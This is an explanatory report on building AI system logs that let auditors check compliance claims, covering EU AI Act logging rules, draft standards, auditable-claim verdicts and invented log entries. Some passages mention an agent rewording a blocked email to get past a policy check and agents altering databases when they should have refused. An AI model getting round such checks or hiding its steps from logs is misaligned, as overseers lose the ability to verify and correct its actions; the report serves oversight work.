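# Designing AI system logs so that compliance can be checked: schemas, reviewers and third-party access

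## What AI system logs contain, and who writes and reads them

A log is the records that software makes automatically while an AI system runs. Each entry describes one event, such as a user sending a request, a model returning an answer or a program deleting a file. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of content. Inputs are the prompts and instructions that reach the model. Outputs are whatever the model produces, including any written-out reasoning and its tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as search a database or send a message. The log may also hold those programs' replies, and metadata such as times, error codes and counts of the text processed.

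Engineers keep logs to fix problems, but other people may also read an AI system's logs to check what an organisation has said about the system. For example, an employer might tell applicants that a recruiter looks at every rejection, or a firm might tell clients that a person approves each email its software sends. Some laws now require certain systems to keep logs, partly to make such checks possible. But even a log with millions of entries can lack the information needed to check a particular statement.

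An AI system in use usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority for non-private purposes. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, takes both definitions from the European Union's AI Act and notes that a deployer can also count as a provider in certain circumstances. If a hospital buys a program to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

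### Two sample entries

The entry below is invented. It comes from such a ranking program, at the moment when it scored one application for a nursing post.

| Field | Value | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | r-70412 | Unique label of this entry | Provider's server |
| Time | 2026-10-14, 09:21:07 UTC | Moment of scoring | Provider's server |
| Event type | applicant_scored | Kind of event | Provider's server |
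| Model version | ranker-3.2 | Exact model in use | Provider's server |
| Deployment | nurses-north | The hospital's own configuration | Provider's server |
| Vacancy | V-118 | Post applied for | Hospital's recruitment software |
| Application | A-5093 | Pointer to the application, without its text | Hospital's recruitment software |
| Output | score 0.61, place 48 of 212 | Result for this applicant | Provider's server |
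| Shortlist length | 40 | Number of applicants who go forward | Hospital's recruitment software |
| Reviewed by | (empty) | Recruiter who looked at the result | Hospital's recruitment software |

The top five fields belong to a compact core that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes for every event in any sector. The rest are specific to hiring and show that this applicant ranked 48th and that the shortlist stopped at 40.

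The empty last field is harder to interpret. It may mean that no recruiter looked at the result, or that one did and the software didn't record it. Whether the hospital kept its promise about rejections depends on which of these happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) run into the same ambiguity when they try to measure how much of a system's activity its log covers. Their measure cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each step may be necessary.

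The other sample comes from an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing a next step and acting through tools. An agent needs a harness, which is the software that runs it, passes on its tool calls, returns the results and usually writes the log. Dubois and colleagues call this a scaffold. In this sample, an insurance firm's agent emails a summary of a claim to an outside adviser.

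| Field | Value | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-14, 13:05:42 UTC | Moment of the tool call | Harness |
| Correlation identifier | c-3307 | Value shared by all entries about this email, in whatever log | Harness |
| Agent | claims-assistant 1.8 | Name and version of the agent | Harness |
| On behalf of | user okafor | Employee who gave the task | Firm's sign-in system |
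| Tool | send_email | Program that the agent called | Model's output |
| Recipient | adviser@example.org | Address on the email | Model's output |
| Attachment | summary.pdf, hash 7c1e… | File name, and a short fingerprint that changes if the file does | Harness |
| Confirmation | okafor, 13:05:39 | Click on "send" in the chat window | Agent's chat interface |
| Result | accepted, message m-88213 | Reply to the tool call | Firm's mail server |

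### Who writes what

In the hiring example, a complete record needs fields from two organisations. The provider's server has the score and the model version, but only the hospital's software could have recorded a recruiter's review.

The harness wrote every line of the email entry, although the values come from five sources. It copied the mail server's reply and the employee's click into the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) centres on this distinction between where a value comes from and who records it. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct, and the paper applies the word to any record that only its own writer backs. In all sixteen agent-building frameworks the study examined, the harness was the only writer of the record. A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote the file and line of source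 code for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave only partial credit on the last.

Other records of the same email exist outside the harness's control. The provider's servers receive each request to the model and may store it. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copies matched their own log byte for byte. The firm's mail gateway, which handles outgoing messages, has its own delivery log, and an outside service, such as the adviser's mail host, has another.

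Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a teaching example in which a firm has three logs, written by the agent, the mail gateway, and an authorization server, a system that issues recorded permissions for particular actions. The gateway log records the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, which the gateway computed itself, but nothing about approval. Approvals are in the authorization server's log, which does not show whether anything was sent. Zhao names the writer of each record because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it, and the field values alone do not show either.

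### Who reads it, and for what

The oldest use of logs is to help engineers find which step went wrong after a failure, and ordinary logs do this well. Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work through fourteen coding tasks, then gave the records to language models from three vendors. The three models named the fault in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because models marked the answers, and human annotators who re-marked a sample were stricter.

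Logs can also be used to monitor a system while it runs. The reader is then an operator or a scanner (a program that searches logs for a defined pattern), and speed matters because a warning is most useful before the system acts, for example before it sends an email. Some monitoring software can also intervene. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a record in every case. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so there is little technical reason to check an agent's actions only after it has taken them.

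Proving afterwards that a system followed a rule is a different task. Nian and colleagues imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it in an employee's name. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. People want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An engineer may start the inquiry, but compliance staff, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court may finish it. None of them was present when the email was sent, and some have no reason to trust the company's account.

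Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, say that developers need the detailed sequence of steps with its errors, and operators need the current warning signs. Auditors need to see which version of a policy applied and what permissions the agent held. The person whose booking or file the agent changed may need only the entry about that change, the authority behind it and a way to have it corrected. Giving everyone the full log may expose private data, while a short summary may leave out evidence that a complainant needs. Shi and DiFranzo propose deriving a separate view for each role from one common record, with the same identifier on every view.

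### Why a log built for repairs may prove nothing

If the adviser complains that the attachment never arrived, the email entry gives an engineer the time, the tool, the address and the mail server's message number, which is plenty to start from. The entry is less useful for checking compliance if the firm has promised that a person approves every external email before it leaves. It records a click three seconds before the send, but the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own software, and no field gives the version of the approval rule then in force.

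The log also omits earlier attempts. In Nian and colleagues' extended version of their example, the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text, and a person approved the second attempt. A log that holds only the database query and the final email looks the same whether the agent was never blocked or got around a block. Nian and colleagues report that existing tools often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them poorly.

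The word "every" in the firm's promise is a bigger problem. An engineer looking for a bug loses little if the log skips some uneventful steps, but when the log is used to check a claim about all external emails, one missing entry may be the violation. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, which accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one similar reason in 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. Of the 365 records that the researchers compared with their outside log, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is misleading.

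Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, attributes such gaps to the reader the log's author had in mind. A programmer writes log lines for a colleague who will read them during an incident, and chooses what to log and how to word it as seems convenient. An audit record is for someone who must reach a judgement, perhaps years later and with some of the material missing. Tallam therefore wants every audit record to follow one fixed format, cover the whole decision, reveal any later alteration, and remain intelligible when neighbouring records are lost. These are design requirements, not findings about existing products. Tallam's phrase "complete by construction" also somewhat obscures the fact that records can be complete only for actions that pass through the component that writes them.

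There is some evidence that the people who build agents have put repair first. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed what the system recorded about its own activity, but only 6 clearly showed at what point a person or a policy could stop an action, and 1 how someone affected could challenge it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts cover only what outsiders can see.

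### Where the idea came from

Auditors of company accounts have long used such trails to follow a payment through invoice, approval and ledger. They also check whether the recorded transactions happened and whether all transactions were recorded. Zhao draws these two checks from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, and notes that auditors look for omissions by starting with outside sources, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing them into the books. Another precedent, from aviation, is the flight data recorder, which captures several types of data each second, whether or not anyone expects a crash.

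Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed audit trails for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), citing flight recorders. They acknowledged that others had argued for something similar under the name of logging. They defined an audit trail as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", possibly extending to design and testing, and judged that AI systems of the time had nothing of the kind. Developers could already produce plenty of raw material, such as code changes and logs of training runs, but they lacked a standard for what a safety-critical system must record, comparable to the ones in industries like nuclear power. The report asked standards bodies to write one with academia and industry.

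Six years later, Ojewale and colleagues made the idea concrete for language models with a list of event types and a small working software library. Their main addition is to put human decisions in the same record as technical events, so that each approval or waiver has its own entry with a name and a reason. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators must piece together which model version was live and who approved it from configuration files, experiment records and email threads. Nian and colleagues object that the scheme covers a model's training, release and monitoring but omits what an agent does in use, including its tool calls, its retries and the tasks it passes to other agents. The objection is fair for agents, though a bank in that position would need both kinds of record.

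Designers of a log meant to settle questions of compliance have to work through several questions in order, because early mistakes are hard to fix later. They first need to know what laws and standards already require, then how to word a requirement so that a record could show whether the system met it, and which events and fields the log needs as a result. Next they need to work out how anyone can tell that the entries are unaltered and that none is missing, who must review the log and what reviewers must do when they find something, and how to give outsiders access they can use. When there are millions of entries, they also need to establish how a reviewer can rely on a search that no person could repeat by hand.

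## What laws and standards require of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of automatic logging, but it lets the providers of almost all these systems decide what the logs contain. Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, typically by their faces). Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, and AI that serves a safety function in a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk. The hospital's ranking program falls under Annex III. The insurance firm's email agent probably falls under neither annex, so the Act's logging rules would not require the firm to record who approved an email.

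No provider has to follow these rules yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to an online edition of *Article 21*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Under the earlier timetable, the whole Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council attributed the postponement partly to the late arrival of technical standards, which are meant to show providers how to comply, and partly to delays in setting up national supervision.

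### Recording, keeping and handing over

*Article 12*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A provider meets this requirement by building a logging function. Other articles require the resulting logs to be kept.

The logging function must be able to record events relevant to risk and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For risk, the log should help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has undergone a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the hospital's ranking program to choose which nurses to make redundant would probably qualify.

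Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after sale, including data from deployers, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in operation, following the provider's instructions, and to pass relevant information back to the provider. The software company might look for a shift in older applicants' scores after an update, and the hospital might look for applications that the program failed to score.

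A record of who reviewed a rejection might help with either kind of monitoring, but Article 12 leaves the provider to decide whether it would. The article's stated purposes do not include letting an outsider check a promise such as the hospital's.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other European or national laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty to keep logs for at least six months.

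Six months may be too short for a dispute about hiring. If a nurse learns a year later that the program ranked older applicants lower, the provider may have already deleted the log entry. The deletion would be lawful unless the system's purpose called for a longer retention period.

Both retention duties cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically and that the organisation in question controls. Any record of a recruiter's review would be in the hospital's recruitment software, which may not count as part of the AI system. In that case, neither duty would cover the only record that could confirm the hospital's promise.

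Under Article 21, a competent authority (a public body that enforces the Act) can obtain logs from the provider, but only those the provider controls. The authority must give reasons for its request and keep what it receives confidential. It can also demand documents showing that the system conforms to the Act, in a language it can easily understand. The article sets no comparable condition for logs, so a provider could hand over millions of entries in its own format, with its own field names. The article gives applicants, journalists and private auditors no right of access.

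### The one case where the law lists fields

Article 12 names four items that the logs of remote biometric identification systems must at least be able to record. The Act treats these systems separately because, according to a 2022 draft, their technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results and discrimination, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a logging standard from BSI, the British standards body, quotes this draft.

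| Item the log must cover | A question it can help to settle | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end, with date and time, of each use | Did the system run outside its permitted hours? | How many faces did it check? |
| Reference database used for the check | Did the operator search the right watchlist? | Who was on the list that day? |
| Input data that led to a match | Does the image resemble the person on the list? | Whom did the system fail to match? |
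| People involved in verifying the result | Did enough people take part? | What did each of them conclude, and when? |

Of the Act's logging requirements, the last item comes closest to letting an auditor test a claim about human review. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration and border control. An auditor could count the people recorded as verifying each match. If nobody is recorded, the auditor could not tell whether someone acted on the match without verification or no one acted on it, in which case the rule would not apply. The list has no field for what happened after the match.

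The first item also depends on what counts as one use. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. The log would then need only one start time and one end time for a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. To work out how often the system raises a false match, an auditor would need the number of faces checked, which the minimum list does not include.

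The minimum also does not require images of people the system did not match. Without them, nobody can use the log to measure how many wanted people the system missed. But storing every passer-by's face would create a serious privacy problem, so this omission is easier to defend than the missing count.

Even with these gaps, the four items give authorities the same starting point for every such system. Hiring programs have no equivalent list. The log of a face search must make it possible to identify the people who verified the result, but the provider of a program that ranks job applicants can decide that the recruiter's name is not relevant.

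### Two standards, both still drafts

Two standards should eventually supply some of the detail that Article 12 omits: ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1, from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical basis for the European one, which adapts it to the Act and maps its own clauses to the Act's requirements.

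Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements mapped to it. Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves. Many will probably log what the European standard requires and little more.

Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft. In November, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, still listed it as a project. An early December copy of StandICT's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, from a European project that tracks standards, listed it as a final draft. Catalogues can lag behind publication, so these entries do not rule out a very recent release.

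The European standard is further behind. CEN-CENELEC opened its draft to comments from national bodies on 28 May 2026, and Serbia's consultation was due to end on 27 July. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would give providers of Annex III systems about six months to adapt before the law applies to them. The presumption of conformity will start only when the Official Journal cites the standard.

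Both drafts are for sale, and only their opening pages are free. Public information about the later clauses comes mostly from the contents lists and from *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. The final wording may differ from the drafts.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in the version that went to a vote in November 2025, requires whoever designs the log to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant and which of the relevant ones to log. Clause 7 sets out triggers, which are occurrences that should cause the system to write an entry, under headings that fall into three groups.

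| Group | Triggers in the contents list |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, outcomes of user requests, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift (a gradual change in how well the model performs), logging of model development for auditability |
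| Human oversight | No further headings; VDE describes the group as interventions by users or operators |

For the hospital, a request to rank applicants and the resulting scores would fit under operation. A recruiter who moves an applicant up the list has intervened, so the change would fit under human oversight. It is less clear whether a recruiter has intervened by reading a rejection and agreeing with it, yet this is the most common event that the hospital's promise covers.

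Clause 8 divides the information to log into required and recommended items. In VDE's account, most of it concerns errors: the error code and message, its severity and impact, the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback, and the steps taken to notify users, escalate and recover. The rest is times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The inclusion of retries is welcome because Nian and colleagues found that existing tools often omit them. But these are mainly the fields an engineer needs to repair a fault, and a breach of the rules may not cause one. For example, an email sent without approval produces no error code if the mail server accepts it.

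In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO/IEC's draft recommends that entries carry a timestamp and, where technically feasible, appear in the order the events occurred, but VDE lists timestamps among the information that clause 8 requires. The draft includes checking that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering in a list of processes that logging "can include". The contents list also has a heading on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, and that section may contain a firmer provision. Under the general clauses as they stand, a provider could build a conforming logging function without testing whether entries were missing.

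The draft is more demanding about documentation. Where applicable, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria the provider uses to decide which events are relevant and which to log. It must also cover the accuracy of the timestamps, any limits due to privacy or storage, and what the system does if the log's memory overflows. An auditor could use this documentation to hold the provider to its own criteria. If the criteria include every recruiter override, and the hospital's other records show one that is missing from the log, the auditor has found a failure even though the standard does not list overrides as a required field.

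#### prEN 18229-1

The European draft makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 binding on those who follow it, and ties the choice of events to the purposes in Article 12. According to its contents list, it covers events that help analyse hazardous situations, indicate a possible substantial modification, or support monitoring by providers and deployers. Four other subclauses correspond to the four biometric items, and another calls for continual reassessment of which events to log.

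The examples of events near the start of the CEN-CENELEC draft include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, use of computing resources, security status and data quality. These would suit a factory controller better than an agent, and the list has no tool calls or approvals. But the draft defines an event much more broadly, as any change of state or circumstances, and a note extends this to an expected change that does not occur.

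Suppose the hospital expects a recruiter to review each rejection within two days. If the deadline passes without a review, the software could log that fact, so an auditor wouldn't have to guess what an empty "Reviewed by" field means. The definition permits such entries but doesn't require them.

CEN-CENELEC also give a fairly strict meaning to "traceability", which Article 12 does not define. The automatic logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log designed only for repairs could fail this test of compliance. The test is still narrow, because a program that ranks job applicants could pass it even if no recruiter read any of the rejections.

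The draft's requirements vary with the possible harm. The provider must answer questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, and the answers determine which additional requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to a cause. For a medical device whose effects take years to appear, this could mean keeping logs far longer than the six months in Article 19.

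CEN-CENELEC define integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from an information-security standard. A supplier may use the word to mean only that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them. A log can meet that narrower definition and still lack half the events, so a buyer who reads "integrity" in a contract should ask which meaning applies.

### Why the schema stayed open

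The BSI proposal was intended to make logs more uniform. It covered the syntax and meaning of log formats, with machine-readable schemas that software could check automatically. The expert who wrote it reasoned that technical data from assessing a system before sale would overlap with data from its logs afterwards, so it would be prudent to have at least a common ontology (an agreed set of concepts with fixed meanings) and a common schema. Providers would be able to add fields for the particular risks of their systems.

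Auditors already assessing AI systems, and an organisation that hoped to become an official assessor, had reported difficulties with metric definitions and with transmitting assessment data, which prompted the proposal. It suggested that a machine-readable schema and an open-source software library could lower costs for small firms and assessors, but gave no figures. In a brief discussion, Commission observers welcomed help for small firms and thought that a "blackbox" that stores data until someone needs it might replace live transmission.

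By October 2024, ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024), the international committee for AI standards, had narrowed the scope of ISO/IEC 24970 to requirements and "guidance on a supporting information model". In the 2025 draft, this model is an example in a non-binding annex.

VDE describes the result as a design that "does not impose a fixed schema", and the draft supports that reading. Entries can vary in structure and content, and even a screenshot can be an entry. The draft lists time, source, event type, content and severity as things an entry "can include". Its closest wording to VDE's is narrower, saying that the logging component, the software or hardware that produces the entries, "does not assume a fixed structure".

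There are good reasons for this freedom. The events logged by a heart monitor, a face-recognition camera and an email agent have little in common beyond a time and a source. ISO/IEC's draft also argues that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the relevance of events shifts as users and conditions change. A compulsory list drawn up in 2023 might well have omitted an agent's tool calls. Logging can also slow a system down and make it larger, and each extra field may hold personal data.

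Two providers can follow the same standard and document their choices, yet produce logs that an authority cannot use to compare their systems. Suppose an authority asks how often recruiters look at rejected applications in two hospitals that use different ranking programs. One program records the name of every recruiter who opens a rejected application. The other writes an entry only when a recruiter changes the ranking, so in its log a recruiter who read all the rejections and agreed with them looks the same as one who read none.

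An open schema also lets the provider under examination choose the evidence. This matters even if the provider is honest, because its engineers will tend to log the events that help them find faults, and the drafts give them plenty of error-related examples to follow.

A short set of mandatory fields, with room for additions, would meet most of the objections to a fixed schema. BSI's proposal leaned toward this approach, Article 12 takes roughly this approach for biometric identification, and Ojewale and colleagues have since proposed core fields for any sector. For hiring programs, the mandatory fields could include the reviewer and the outcome of the review, without setting any requirements for heart monitors.

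The closest current substitute for a common log format is the ISO/IEC draft's requirement that each provider specify the data structures its log uses. An authority with two such specifications could write a program to translate one log into the other's format. The translation would work only for events that both providers had chosen to record.

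## Stating the requirement so that records can settle it

Neither the AI Act nor the draft standards specify what most logs must contain, so an auditor who wants to check a promise has to work out which records would settle it. Zhao argues that this work starts with the promise. An auditor can't check "our agent is safe" against any log, however detailed, because the promise doesn't define "safe" or specify the period it covers and whose records count.

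Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and the claim must name who writes each one. The parties must agree on all of this before anyone reaches a verdict.

The hospital's promise that a recruiter looks at every rejection specifies none of the four. The table gives an invented version that specifies them all. It also shows what could go wrong with each one if the hospital left it undecided until someone had read the log.

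| Element | Auditable version of the promise | Risk if the hospital leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Recruitment rule 4, version 2: before the hospital sends a rejection, a signed-in recruiter must open the application and record a decision | The hospital judges October's rejections by a rule that it relaxed in November |
| Actions and period | All rejections for nursing posts sent from 1 to 31 October 2026 | Whoever reads the log first picks the month or department that suits them |
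| Records and writers | Delivery log of rejection letters, written by the mail gateway; review log, written by the recruitment software | The auditor finds out too late that a record doesn't exist, or that the team under examination wrote all of them |
| Decision rule | One letter without an earlier review contradicts the claim, provided the review log is complete for October | The two sides argue over whether one exception matters, and each knows which answer it needs |

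Fixing the exact text of the policy also helps when a language model does the checking, because an organisation could otherwise choose the wording afterwards to get the verdict it wanted. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent republished copyrighted material from a public health website. The model judging the agent rated this conduct safe under one wording of the policy and unsafe under two others, although all three had the same meaning.

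Naming the records early also gives the hospital time to ask the provider to keep the program's scores beyond the six-month legal minimum, if the auditor will need them.

### What the method borrows from auditors

Zhao adapts these conditions from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checks other than audits or reviews of past accounts. In these checks, a practitioner gathers evidence about somebody's statement and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine that there are suitable criteria for judging the statement, and must expect to obtain the evidence. In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

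Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Either measure could work, but a reader who doesn't know which one the firm used will misunderstand the result. The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, and "a recruiter looks at" is probably too vague.

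The IAASB also bars a practitioner from agreeing to change the terms of the work without a reasonable justification. After a justified change, the practitioner must still take account of the evidence obtained before it. If the hospital learns during an audit that surgery vacancies have many unreviewed rejections, it cannot drop surgery from the scope and have the auditor disregard them.

Zhao borrows only this structure and leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to the people relying on the result). Without materiality, Zhao's verdicts are stricter than an accountant's. One unreviewed rejection among ten thousand contradicts a claim that recruiters review every rejection, whereas an accountant might judge the error too small to affect the conclusion. A hospital that expects a few slips could more honestly claim that recruiters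 review at least 99 per cent of rejections, though that claim would need a different decision rule.

### The three verdicts

Zhao's main decision rule applies to claims that every action of some kind meets a stated policy.

- The claim is **contradicted** when the required records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a review, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
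- The claim is **supported** when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- The claim is **undecidable** in all other cases, and the audit names the missing record.

One well-documented violation can contradict a claim even if the rest of the records are poor. Supporting a claim is much harder because it also requires evidence that no action is missing from the records, and Zhao proves that the audited party's own log cannot provide this.

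A missing log entry shows a violation only if the log is complete for the relevant period. Suppose the mail gateway shows a rejection letter for application A-5093, and the review log has no entry for it. If the review log is complete for October, no recruiter opened the application that month before the letter went out, which contradicts the claim that a recruiter reviewed it first. But if the hospital lost two days of the log during a server move, a recruiter may have opened the application on one of those days, and an auditor who reported a violation could be accusing the hospital falsely.

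Under this rule, an organisation with something to hide does better with a lost log than with a complete one. Zhao proposes reporting the loss as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. One solution is to add a second policy about the records themselves, for example that the hospital must be able to produce a review entry for every rejection for two years. A missing entry would then violate that policy, whatever the recruiter did.

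Accountants also distinguish between missing evidence and a material error. Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. If the statement is materially wrong, the practitioner must give a qualified or adverse conclusion. If both problems occur, the report must describe both. Readers of an AI audit should likewise not treat "undecidable" as a pass.

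Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, then count correct verdicts and false accusations and measure how long each check takes. Until someone runs it, the case for the method rests on its logic and on the long use of similar rules in auditing.

### Four claims that operators often make

Zhao applies the definition to six common claims. One concerns a person's approval of outgoing messages, and another concerns the score from an evaluation. The table covers the other four.

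| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the record of each run for the model, its tool definitions and each control, matching the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | Each action with the values that determine its effect and a correlation identifier, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
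| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and the chain of entries checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; completeness tested against a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules that turn on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |

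The claim about the documented agent has to be checked against the record of the run, because a settings file shows only what the agent could do. Recording the model's name is not enough, since the same model behaves differently if someone removes the approval step or adds a tool. The insurance firm's sample entry gives the agent's version but no version for its tools or its approval rule, so it could not settle this claim. Documentation templates may not help much. A draft from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could match its documentation exactly and still have switched off a control that isn't in the documentation.

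To check that every external action is in the log, an auditor has to compare it with the independent record in both directions. As with company accounts, one direction tests whether the recorded emails went out and the other whether any are missing. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, expresses the result as a ratio:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those for which the auditor finds at least one valid entry. N has to come from a source other than the log, such as the gateway's rules or a description of the workflow. If the firm counts only what it logged, each missing event drops out of N as well, and coverage looks perfect. Even if M equals N, the log may be incomplete, because the list of expected events may have gaps. For instance, an agent that sends a message through a website may bypass the mail gateway.

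"Complete and tamper-proof" combines two claims that need separate tests. Signatures and chained entries can expose some later changes, but an unaltered log can still be missing events. "Tamper-proof" is also too strong, because a check can at best find signs of tampering, not show that it is impossible. A buyer who sees this phrase in a contract should ask which record the agent does not write.

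The claim about policy P depends on what the policy contains. Nian and colleagues focus on "structural policies", which a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field needed to check a rule, the record cannot show whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. For example, the insurance firm might allow its agent to send outside advisers only documents marked as shareable. The sample entry includes the attachment's name and fingerprint but not its marking, so no number of such entries would show whether the agent followed this rule.

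Most real policies mix rules that can be checked from a log field with others that no field could settle. An auditor therefore has to go through a policy clause by clause before deciding what the log can help check.

### Which requirements a log can settle

Logs are most useful for checking rules about particular events, such as who approved a payment or whether an agent called a forbidden tool. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 policies written for a simulated flight-booking agent and reports that fixed rules could check 16 of them from the tool calls, replies and database state. These 16 included limits on passenger numbers and a ban on certain destinations. The researchers designed both the policies and the booking system, so company policies may contain fewer rules this easy to check.

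A simple check of events can also outperform a language model that has more information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In a sample of 120, people confirmed 11 cases in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. A rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred caught all 11. A small language model that read the conversations missed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it was given. The strongest model tested caught all 11 when it had the policy, but it wrongly marked 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right as failures.

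The two-fact rule worked because someone had fixed the policy in advance by deciding which tasks called for a change. The rule checked nothing else, and it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about a change. In most of those 29, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

Some rules about events depend on facts outside the agent's log. If the insurance firm forbids emails to advisers whose contracts have ended, the recipient's address doesn't show whether the contract was still in force. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study such violations, in which an action looks valid and has the user's approval but breaks a rule because of something the agent couldn't see. In their tests, a checker with access to such facts did substantially better than one that examined only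 content. An auditable claim should therefore name the contracts register as one of the required records.

#### Fairness and robustness

No single log entry can confirm that the ranking program doesn't disadvantage older nurses, because the claim is about a pattern. An auditor would have to compare shortlisting rates across age groups, with enough applicants to rule out chance. The log doesn't record ages, so the auditor would also need the applications. A difference in rates might still have a lawful explanation, which the log wouldn't contain.

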